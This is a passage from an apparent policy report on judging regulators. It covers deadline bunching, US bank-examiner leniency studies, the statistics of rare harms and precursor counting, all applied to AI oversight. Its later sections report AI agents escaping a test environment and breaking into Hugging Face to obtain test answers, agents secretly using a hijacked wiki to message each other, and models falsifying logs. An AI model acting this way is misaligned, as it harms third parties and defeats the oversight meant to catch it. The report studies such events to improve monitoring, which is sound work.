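Next the assessor needs to estimate how many decisions would have fallen in the last two months without the limit. The best source is a period with no limit or a different limit. Otherwise the assessor can fit a smooth curve to the months further from the limit and use its prediction. Suppose the prediction is 30 of every 100 decisions. Regulator A made 30 in those months and B made 75, an excess of 45. Chance alone would usually move the number by about 5 either way, so B's excess is far too large to be luck.

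Bunching shows that the limit affects when staff decide, but a careful team may use all the time it has. To find out whether quality suffers, the assessor compares later problems among approvals inside the bunch with those among approvals outside it. Every product needs the same period of follow-up, say five years, or older approvals will look worse because they have had longer to go wrong. The comparison should cover changes to instructions and warnings as well as withdrawals, and adjust for how difficult each case looked early on. Reviewers can easily provide that information by rating each application's difficulty in its first month, before the deadline can affect their judgement.

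Small regulators will struggle with this step because they make too few decisions. The corrected figures from 2008 covered 314 drugs, and the 10-point gap still had a margin of error of about 8 points. With a fifth as many drugs, the margin would be about 18 points, and the same gap could be due to chance. A regulator that makes only a few dozen decisions a year should pool several years of data, or ask outside experts to review a sample of files from inside and outside the bunch without knowing which is which.

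If refusals also cluster just before the time limit, staff may be turning down applications they had no time to finish reviewing. To check, the assessor can compare the share of these applications that the regulator later approved without important new evidence with the same share for applications refused earlier.

The clock should stop while a firm supplies missing evidence, as it does for some applications to Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority. The regulator should log what it asked for and publish the total waiting time next to the time on the clock, to prevent abuse. A cluster of trivial requests just before the limit would show that staff were using the pause to get more time.

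Finally, the regulator should publish the full distribution of decision times each year, including the slowest cases. Just missing a deadline then matters less, because readers can tell a decision that is two days late from one that is a year late. Staff also still have a reason to finish overdue cases.

The test detects only harm caused by the deadline, so it can't replace a check on the regulator's overall standard. A regulator that is equally careless all year will have the same rate of problems inside and outside the bunch, and one that approves everything on the first day will have no bunch.

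### Testing windows for AI models

Developers usually release a model whether or not an AI safety institute has finished testing it, so staff who are short of time skip or shorten tests. The time available for testing can be very short compared with a drug review. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, but OpenAI did that work itself. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025.

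An institute should record the length of the window for every model, and a few other facts with it:

- the dates on which access began, the institute reported its findings and the model came out;
- whether the testers had the version that the developer released, or an earlier one;
- which tests the institute had planned, and which it completed.

The second date matters because a finding that arrives the day before release leaves the developer no time to act on it. If most findings arrive in the last two days, the institute has a bunching problem, even when it completes every test. A change of version should stop the clock, or restart it for the tests it affects, as missing evidence does for a drug.

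Comparing models that had short testing windows with models that had long ones would be misleading. Developers may allow more time for the models that worry them most, and those would probably have more problems regardless of the testing. The institute can avoid this by finishing its planned tests after release and counting the additional weaknesses it finds. Suppose it completes 24 of 40 planned tests in a 12-day window and finds five serious weaknesses, then runs the other 16 on the same version after release and finds three more. Because the window was short, the developer learns about three of the eight weaknesses only after the public has the model. The institute finds this out within weeks, while the FDA may take years to discover that a label was wrong.

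The same figures can justify a shorter window. If the late tests reveal nothing serious in 20 models in a row, the institute is probably asking for more time than it needs, and it should drop some tests or run them later so that developers don't face delays that don't improve safety.

An institute could complete a larger share of its test plan by planning fewer tests, so it should file the plan with an outside body before access begins. It also needs to be free to refuse a testing window that is far too short, and a target for the number of models tested would discourage it from refusing. Publishing the length of the window and the share of the plan completed alongside each result would show how thorough each test was.

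## Comparing supervisors to detect leniency: the banking evidence

A regulator that imposes few penalties may be lenient, or it may oversee firms that behave well. An assessor can't tell which is true from the test for bunching before deadlines, or from the regulator's own records, where a lenient inspector will also have written down fewer faults. The assessor needs a second opinion on the same firms. American bank supervision has produced thousands of these since the 1990s, as a by-product of a law meant to reduce paperwork.

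### The confidential rating

Examiners visit most American banks every 12 or 18 months. They read loan files, question the managers and then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating is called CAMELS, after the six things examiners score: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank rated 1 or 2 causes little concern, while one rated 4 or 5 counts as a "problem bank".

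Supervisors keep the ratings confidential, but a bad one raises the premium a bank pays for deposit insurance and can stop it from merging or opening branches. Banks therefore have good reason to prefer a lenient examiner. Every agency uses the same scale, which is a great advantage for researchers with access to the ratings.

### Two examiners, one bank

Comparing two agencies' average ratings would be misleading, because American banks can choose their supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks with a national charter. A bank with a state charter answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve (the central bank) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). If weak banks tend to choose a lenient agency, its average rating could make it look harsh.

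The Riegle Act of 1994 made it possible to avoid this problem. To spare state-chartered banks two examinations in the same year, it encouraged state and federal examiners to take turns. The schedule is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the bank's health. Suppose a bank receives a 1 from every state team and a 2 from every federal team. For both to be right, its health would have to worsen before each federal examination and recover before each state one. Chance might explain that pattern at one bank, but not across thousands.

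Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the rotation to compare ratings from 1996 to 2010. In simplified form, they estimated

rating = bank's own level + level for that quarter + β × federal + error

where "federal" is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did. The first term removes lasting differences between banks, and the second removes recessions and other events that affect every bank at once. That leaves β as the difference between the two sets of examiners.

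Federal examiners were tougher on all six components, especially management, where examiners have the most discretion. They downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap is slightly smaller in the raw counts, where federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners made 38%. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed their federal colleagues' downgrades.

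Banks responded to the difference by reporting more bad loans, more capital and lower profits in the quarters after a federal examination. Some of these changes began two quarters before the federal team arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for a stricter examination. If so, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

The rotation covers only banks that scored 1 or 2 at their last examination, and it leaves out the largest banks. The results therefore apply to how examiners treat smaller, apparently healthy banks.

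### Whether the states were lenient or the federal agencies severe

A gap between two examiners' ratings doesn't show which of them is wrong, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their bailout money from the 2008 crisis, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at bigger discounts.

They found a similar pattern for individual banks. Banks that federal regulators had rated worse than state regulators had were more likely to become problem banks later. A one-standard-deviation increase in this gap raised the likelihood by 40%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so the examiners whose judgement is in question also decide the outcome. Failures and bailouts that weren't repaid are better tests, but they compare whole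 states, which differ in many other ways. The evidence suggests that state regulators were more lenient, but it doesn't prove that their leniency caused the failures.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the same banks before and after the rotation began. Federal examiners had previously taken part in every examination. Once they took part in only every other one, state-chartered banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks outside the scheme. The reform had made supervision more lenient overall, without relaxing any rules, by halving the number of visits from the stricter agency.

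To find out why states were lenient, they checked what made the gap wider.

| Possible reason | Difference between states or periods (one standard deviation) | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the local economy | Higher unemployment | About 50% wider |
| Concern for the local economy | Slower growth in house prices | About 20% wider |
| Lack of resources | Less of the budget spent on training | About 10% wider |
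| Lack of resources | Fewer examiners leaving for jobs in finance | About 25% wider |

State examiners were most lenient when jobs were scarce, which is when weak banks most need attention. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference, so counting staff would have missed the problem that measuring their training and experience revealed.

The last row is also relevant to the "revolving door", the theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. States whose examiners often moved into finance were the least lenient, the opposite of what we would expect if the revolving door were the main cause of leniency. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that banks hire able examiners, and that able examiners are stricter. They found no support for the revolving door, but they didn't rule it out. Their figure for moves into finance, taken from online CVs, had to measure both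 ability and temptation, so a strong effect of ability could hide a weak effect of temptation.

### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) read a draft of the study and objected to nearly all of it. Its letter to the researchers (CSBS 2012) said that state and federal examiners constantly share information, attend each other's meetings and often agree on a rating together, so no rating belongs to one agency alone. This is a fair description of supervision, but it doesn't explain why the two sets of ratings differed, since cooperation would make them more alike.

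CSBS also pointed out that in the draft, the FDIC was more likely than the states to both upgrade and downgrade banks. This is no longer true in the 2013 version, where the FDIC made 60% of the downgrades but only 46% of the upgrades among banks it shared with the states.

Two of the complaints are stronger. The first is that the study opens with the collapse of Washington Mutual, which no state supervised. The second is that the study assumes the harsher rating must be correct, which CSBS rejected. State examiners may know that a local employer is about to reopen, or that a bank's managers have handled a downturn well before. CSBS added that during the crisis, examiners found it harder to justify a 2 than a harsher 3, which would be a bias towards severity. The figures on bank failures are evidence against part of this objection, but only for the average bank.

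The letter also objected to the draft's statement that the banks had captured their state supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues had dropped that conclusion by 2013, and their results fit leniency without capture much better.

### Do supervisors know, and do they act?

A regulator may miss a problem, or see it and do nothing. The two need different remedies, and more recent work separates them. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) examines confidential records of more than 200,000 American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023, when about 550 banks failed.

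Supervisors usually knew a bank was in trouble before it failed. In the last year before a failure, 70% of ratings were a 5 and 7% were a 1 or 2. A bank rated 5 had a 30% chance of failing within three years, compared with 6% for a bank rated 4 and almost none for a bank rated 1 or 2.

They were much worse at spotting trouble early. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) presented a further test at Columbia University, which measures how often a bank that will fail looks riskier than one that will not. Random guessing would pick the right bank 50% of the time.

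| Prediction based on | Failure within one year | Failure four to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' rating | 96% | 66% |
| Simple figures from the bank's accounts | 94% | 78% |

Four or five years ahead, rapid growth in lending was a better warning than the examiners' opinion. An assessor who tests ratings only against failures in the following year will therefore judge the examiners too generously. Part of the one-year accuracy is also automatic, because supervisors decide when to close a bank. The revised version of the paper stresses that they base this decision on the bank's reported equity, and that this figure partly reflects losses that examiners made the bank admit. Correia and colleagues call this information "hard", but supervisors helped to produce it.

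Supervisors also acted on what they knew. The average gap between examinations fell from 415 days to 177 in a failing bank's last year. More than 80% of failing banks had faced public enforcement action, compared with 35% of other banks. After an examination in that last year, a failing bank had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards and a 2% chance of revising it upwards.

To measure what strictness achieves, Correia and colleagues returned to the rotation. Early in the 2008 crisis, the schedule happened to send federal examiners to some banks and state examiners to others. Busy supervisors then concentrated on the banks that someone had already marked as troubled, so the first visit affected how strictly they treated a bank for years. By their estimates, strict supervision had these effects:

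- A bank's chance of failing during the crisis rose by 3.2 percentage points, when the average was 3.4%.
- Banks that failed closed more than a year sooner.
- Each failure cost the deposit insurance fund less, by about 9% of the bank's assets. The average cost was about 23%.
- Growth in lending between 2008 and 2013 was about 6 percentage points lower.

The figures for speed and cost rest on only 116 failures, and the one for cost is only marginally significant.

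The first effect seems to contradict the earlier study, in which leniency went with more failures. Both can be true, because a strict supervisor closes a weak bank now, while a lenient one lets it carry on, and some of these banks fail later at greater expense. Counting failures therefore rewards leniency in the short run. An assessor should look at what each failure cost and how long the supervisor had known about the weakness.

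Correia and colleagues acknowledge that better supervision does not explain all of the lower cost. Strict supervisors probably closed some healthier banks, which are cheaper to close, and a few of those might have recovered. Lending to businesses that had little to do with the housing crash also fell. A fair assessment has to include these harms, which are banking's equivalent of wrongful refusals.

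### What examiners add to the accounts

If a computer could predict every rating from a bank's accounts, examiners would add nothing. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, tested this by modelling the ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent firms that own banks, from 2005 to 2023. The Federal Reserve rates all of these companies, so differences between agencies don't affect the results. The model explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. An outsider could predict less, because the model also used each company's previous rating, which is confidential.

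They then studied how much tougher or softer each rating was than predicted. Ratings differed more from the prediction when examiners visited in person and when they worked near the bank. Visits mattered mainly for companies without publicly traded shares, about which outsiders know least, as one would expect if examiners were learning things that the accounts don't show. A rating one grade tougher than predicted led a company to shrink its assets by 5.9%. Unexpectedly soft ratings preceded a small rise in bad loans.

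However, some of the remainder is the examiner's temperament, since examiners who were tough on one company tended to be tough on others. Strictness also varied over time. Ratings were softest relative to the model during the 2008 crisis, toughest in 2014, and soft again before the bank failures of 2023.

An assessor can adapt this method where no second regulator exists, by comparing each decision with a prediction based on similar past cases. This will pick out an unusually lenient examiner, but it can't detect leniency that all the examiners share, because the predictions are based on their own past decisions.

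### The Office of Thrift Supervision

American savings banks, known as thrifts, used to have their own federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS was funded by the fees that thrifts paid, and a bank that disliked its supervisor could change its charter and pay its fees to a different one. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the OTS in 2007 after one of its previous supervisors had begun to examine its property appraisals more closely and the other had criticised a risky type of mortgage.

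The largest thrift, Washington Mutual, paid the OTS at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12–15% of the agency's revenue, according to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. It collapsed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the biggest bank failure in American history. InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* (2010) reported the Senate panel's conclusion that the OTS had been too close to the bank's executives to stop years of shoddy lending. The OTS was merged into other agencies in 2011.

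Charging fees doesn't always make a regulator lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners, whose departments also charge banks, were especially lenient towards large banks, which pay the most. But large banks also employ the most people and are the hardest to understand, so the fees may not be the reason. The OTS was under more pressure to be lenient than most agencies because so much of its income came from one firm that could switch regulators. An assessor can check for this danger in an afternoon by finding out what share of a regulator's budget comes from its largest payer and whether that firm could move to another regulator.

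### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank still had a rating of 2 when it failed in March 2023, after losses on a huge portfolio of government-backed bonds frightened its depositors, many of whom were uninsured. In a review published the next month, the Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, put the blame first on the bank's managers. It also found that the Fed's own supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open warnings, three times the average for similar banks.

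A scorecard that counted warnings would have made those supervisors look like the strictest in the country. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that supervisors had known since as early as 2018 of problems at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed the same week, and had not taken enforcement action. GAO recommended measurable criteria for when a warning must lead to stronger action. How long warnings stay open and what share of them the bank has resolved would be far better measures than the number issued.

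The review traced part of the delay to a change in culture. Supervisory practice had put more weight on "reducing burden on firms" and on the evidence staff needed before acting, which made them slower and more reluctant to escalate, according to passages quoted in JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*. Extracts in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* show that no formal policy required this. Staff had picked it up from discussions and from watching colleagues. The bank had also earned a good rating as a smaller firm, which made later downgrades harder, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*.

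Others dispute this account. Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision until 2021, told Bloomberg News in *Fed Bosses Steered Examiners Away From Probing Problems Like SVB* that it was "not true" that guidance had been weakened. A witness affiliated with the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had been looking at the wrong things, and that they needed to focus on core financial risks more than they needed to be tougher. That argument is compatible with the 31 warnings, because a team can be strict about management processes while being lenient about the risk that matters.

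Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reports that the Federal Reserve's Washington staff had rated the San Francisco office's supervision positively before the bank failed. Reviews by a head office provide little independent check if it shares its branches' assumptions.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Michelle Bowman, who now runs supervision at the Federal Reserve, thinks examiners had become too harsh on matters of judgement. In a February 2025 speech, she asked why so many banks in good financial condition had poor supervisory ratings. The Federal Reserve has since revised how it rates large banks and adopted new operating principles for examiners. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that ratings have risen and that supervisors have closed or downgraded many of their instructions to banks.

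The research partly supports Bowman. Examiners differ most where they have most discretion, and some are persistently tougher than others. But Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that examiners' judgement contains useful information, and Silicon Valley Bank's first weakness was its management. Ratings may have risen because banks are healthier or because the scale has become easier. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) supports the first explanation, describing banks' capital and liquidity as strong. To separate the two, the Federal Reserve could have examiners re-rate a sample of old cases under the new rules and publish how many ratings change.

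In March 2026 Bowman announced an outside review of the 2023 bank failures, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*. An outside reviewer is a good idea in principle, because the Federal Reserve wrote the first review. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July called the new review potentially wasteful and said the firm conducting it had reportedly asked for two extensions.

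Senators have also asked Bowman about reports that examiners were pressured or removed after bank executives complained. Though unconfirmed, the reports closely resemble how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treated inspectors at Southwest and Northwest. GAO has suggested another safeguard, rotating the FDIC staff who oversee large banks so that they don't grow too close to the managers. The FAA rejected the same idea as too expensive.

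### A paired comparison

Any regulator with two teams can copy the bank rotation on a small scale. Suppose both teams rate the same 200 firms. Team A downgrades 20 and team B downgrades 10, including 6 that both teams downgrade.

| | B downgrades | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A downgrades** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **A does not** | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The teams agree about 182 firms, and those firms can't show which team is stricter. The evidence is in the 18 disagreements, where A alone downgraded 14 firms and B alone downgraded 4. If the teams were equally strict, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 4 or fewer heads in 18 tosses is

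(1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 262,144 = 0.015

An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the assessor doubles the probability to get about 0.03. This is McNemar's test. Equally strict teams would produce a split at least this uneven about 3 times in 100, so a real difference is the more likely explanation. A downgrades an estimated 5 more firms in every 100 than B, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 9.

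The assessor needs the results for each firm as well as the totals, because the same totals of 20 and 10 downgrades can give very different probabilities. If all 10 of B's downgrades had been among A's 20, the split would have been 10 to 0 and the probability 0.002. If A and B had downgraded no firms in common, the split would have been 20 to 10 and the probability 0.10.

Small regulators can use the test, but they need at least six disagreements. The probability that five would all go the same way by chance is 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A regulator that oversees 20 AI developers might have to combine several years of ratings. The method would also suit second reviews of AI models.

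Neither team should see the other's rating before giving its own. The bank rotation allowed this, and CSBS identified it as the weak point. If the teams can't visit at the same time, team A should go first to a randomly chosen half of the firms, and team B should go first to the other half. The teams shouldn't be rewarded for agreeing, because they could do that most easily by copying each other's ratings.

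### Using later failures to decide who was right

The 14 to 4 split shows that A is stricter than B, but not whether A is too severe, B is too lenient, or both are too lenient. To find out, the assessor follows all 200 firms for several years and compares the 14 that only A downgraded with the rest. The table shows two possible results.

| Group | Firms | Later failures, if B was lenient | Later failures, if A was severe |
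|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams downgraded | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A downgraded | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Only B downgraded | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither downgraded | 176 | 3 | 3 |

In the first result, 43% of the firms that only A downgraded went on to fail, compared with 2% of those that neither team downgraded. A had identified real problems that B missed or excused. In the second result, none of the 14 firms that only A downgraded failed, so A's extra downgrades look unnecessary. That conclusion is less secure. It takes more cases to show that a regulator is too severe than to show that it is too lenient, because even with no failures among 14 firms, the true failure rate could be nearly 20%.

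A downgrade can also prevent the failure it predicts. If A's warning leads a firm to raise more capital and survive, the firm will count against A as a false alarm. The assessor should therefore check what each of the 14 firms changed after the downgrade, and whether the fault A described was there. Where the risk is modest, the regulator can also choose one team's rating at random for each firm, act only on that rating, and keep the other sealed. The assessor can then see what happens without intervention by looking at the firms that A would have downgraded but that were treated according to B's rating. This would be indefensible for a serious hazard, so there the assessor has to rely on the firms' files.

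## Harm measures when AI harms are rare or delayed

American banks fail often enough for researchers to check examiners' ratings against the failures. AI disasters are too rare for this kind of check, so a government that graded its AI regulator by counting them would, in most years, record zero whether the regulator was careful or negligent.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each of n AI systems has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe, and that what happens with one has no bearing on the others. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that remains plausible after a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

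(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 30 systems with no catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence (9.5% without the approximation). If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 30 systems would be less than one in 20.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models. Even if 30 models had caused no catastrophe, the risk per model could still be nearly one in ten. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 models without a catastrophe, far more than the number of advanced models developers release.

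The uncertainty is actually greater, because the cases are not independent. Models from one developer share training methods and safeguards, so one flaw can affect them all. If 30 models amount to only six independent cases, the exact upper limit rises to 39%.

Clean records are more useful for products that are used very heavily. If doctors have used a scan reader three million times without a serious injury, the rate of serious injury is probably below one in a million uses, provided that somebody would have noticed an injury.

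### How many events it takes to see a change

Ministers usually want to know whether things are improving. Suppose harmful events happen independently at a known average rate, so that an assessor expects m of them in a given period, and that new rules then halve the rate. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number. A conventional test has two requirements:

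- If nothing has changed, the assessor should have at most a 5% chance of announcing an improvement. The count must therefore fall to m − 1.645√m or below.
- If the rate has halved, the assessor should have an 80% chance of noticing. That cut-off must therefore be at least m/2 + 0.842√(m/2).

Setting the two expressions equal gives m/2 = 2.24√m, so √m is 4.48 and m is about 20. The exact probabilities agree closely. When 20 events are expected at the original rate, the assessor announces an improvement if 12 or fewer occur. This happens 3.9% of the time if the rate is unchanged and 79% of the time if it has halved.

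| True fall in the rate | Events expected at the old rate | Time needed at 1 event a year | Time needed at 100 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 20 | 20 years | 10 weeks |
| One quarter | 90 | 90 years | 11 months |
| One tenth | 600 | 600 years | 6 years |

If the assessor has to estimate the old rate from an earlier period of the same length, detecting a halving takes about 37 expected events instead of 20. Detecting a doubling takes only about nine expected events. This helps somewhat if the assessor is worried about leniency, but at one event a year it would still take nine years.

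### Precursors in nuclear power and aviation

The solution, shown in the last column of the table, is to count something more frequent than disasters, such as precursors. A precursor is an event that falls short of serious harm but is a known step towards it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run an accident precursor programme since 1979. Its staff review inspectors' findings and the event reports that power plants must file. They enter what went wrong into a risk model of the plant and calculate how likely the event was to end in damage to the reactor core. The NRC classes the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

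In a simplified example of the calculation, a plant loses its outside electricity supply. It has two emergency generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and if both fail the operators have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. The probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 25,000. If one generator was already out for repair, the probability is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. In both cases power is restored and nobody is hurt, but core damage was 50 times as likely in the second.

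The method has some historical support. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and its core did not melt. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

Davis-Besse also shows how a precursor can expose leniency. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. A count of injuries would have missed this, but the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. The NRC had earlier let the plant run several weeks past the date by which it wanted plants of this type inspected, and its own inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner expense.

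Aviation regulators rely more on simple rates than on risk models. The FAA sorts runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake, into four grades of severity. It tracks the rate of the two worst grades per million take-offs and landings. In 2023 it recorded about 1,750 incursions, of which just over 20 were in those two grades. Serious incursions are a better indicator than the total because their count depends less on people's willingness to report.

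Counting precursors prevents harm only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found that helicopters and airliners there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in a little over three years. The FAA had the data but had left the helicopter route open. An assessor should therefore record both the number of precursors and how quickly the regulator responds to clusters of them.

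### Precursors for AI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an event that fits the definition. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on its models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. The financial damage was limited and nobody was injured, but the same behaviour directed at a hospital or power company could do serious harm.

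An AI regulator or institute could start with a short list like this one.

| Precursor | Path to serious harm | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model gains access to systems outside its test environment | It attacks third parties or escapes the developer's control | The count depends on how hard the developer looks |
| A model falsifies its activity logs | Staff lose the ability to notice and stop dangerous behaviour | Better concealment also lowers the count |
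| A user gets past the safeguards on weapons or hacking advice | An attacker receives help that works | Much of the advice may be useless or already public |
| An intruder reaches the network that holds a model's weights | A thief runs the model without safeguards | Companies may keep break-ins secret |
| A radiologist catches a tumour that an AI scan reader missed | A busier radiologist would have let the error through | The count falls if radiologists stop checking |
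| A robotaxi enters a closed road or stops in the path of traffic | It hits someone | Rates vary with the difficulty of the routes |
| An automatic limit blocks a trading model's order | The same order, unblocked, causes large losses | A firm can change the count by moving the limit |

A precursor must be shown to predict the harm before it enters a scorecard. Suppose 100 hospitals of similar size use the same AI scan reader, and an assessor counts the precursors per 1,000 scans at each. Over the next two years, the 20 hospitals with the highest rates have 12 serious missed diagnoses and the other 80 have four. This precursor meets the requirement, because the top 20 would have had only about three of the 16 missed diagnoses if it had no connection with harm.

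The number of errors radiologists catch might well fail as a measure of harm, because the hospitals that check most carefully will record the most catches and may have the fewest injuries. The assessor could fix this by having outside radiologists re-read the same number of randomly chosen scans at every hospital, so that the count no longer depends on how carefully each hospital checks.

Nobody can run this test for a catastrophe that has never happened. The best substitute is the NRC's approach of dividing the path to a catastrophe into steps and gathering evidence on each. For an escaped model, the assessor would want to know how often models escape, how often they then enter someone else's systems, and how quickly staff stop them. The likelihood that an intrusion leads to mass harm remains a matter of judgement, and the assessor should say so when publishing it.

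The assessor should also repeat the test after the measure becomes a target, because firms may lower the precursor count without reducing the danger, for example by classifying escapes as configuration errors. Precursor counts fail the refuse-all check, so the assessor should report them per unit of use, next to the number of wrongful refusals.

### The incident reports that exist in late 2026

Developers see most precursors first, so outsiders depend on what the law requires developers to report. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the reporting laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for the most advanced models. Arnold and Llerena note that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to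 get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the event shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. These laws will therefore produce few reports of precursors.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The California Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year, and its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first.

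That summary may contain little information. In August, a state official told a hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

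New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, under a new office in the state's financial regulator (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The December 2025 version gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what a report must contain: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. California requires the same four items. An assessor would also need to know when the developer discovered the incident, who discovered it and how much the model was being used at the time.

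Under one of the European Union's two reporting channels, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed receiving such a report from OpenAI, whose agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the takeover. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI was prompt.

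According to Euronext, officials had earlier said that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about other incidents before they became public. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened and what they had changed in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This suggests that the reports it already had were not a full count.

The other channel covers high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and AI in medical devices. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities (DLA Piper, 2025). But the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products from 2 August 2028 (VdA). If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office will supervise the system and receive the incident reports (Orrick,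 *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

Britain has nothing comparable for its AI Security Institute. Asked in Parliament how the institute systematically learns of incidents in critical infrastructure, the minister described its cooperation with developers but named no reporting channel (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

For now, the only substantial public counts come from voluntary databases and news monitoring.

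| Source | What it collects | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents reported by developers | None, though the Commission has confirmed one filing |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | None before the first annual summary |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | None, as the law is not yet in effect |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms, from public submissions and its editors' research | 362 for 2025 |
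| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards, from news articles | About 17,048 in all |

### Why more reports can be good news

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This 55% rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI at the same level of danger, or more effort to find incidents.

Atherton (2026), the database's editor, describes in *AI Incident Roundup* a deliberate search through Kosovo's media for incidents that the international press had missed. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. It had gained 109 in the previous quarter, so the Kosovo entries equal more than a third of the increase. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

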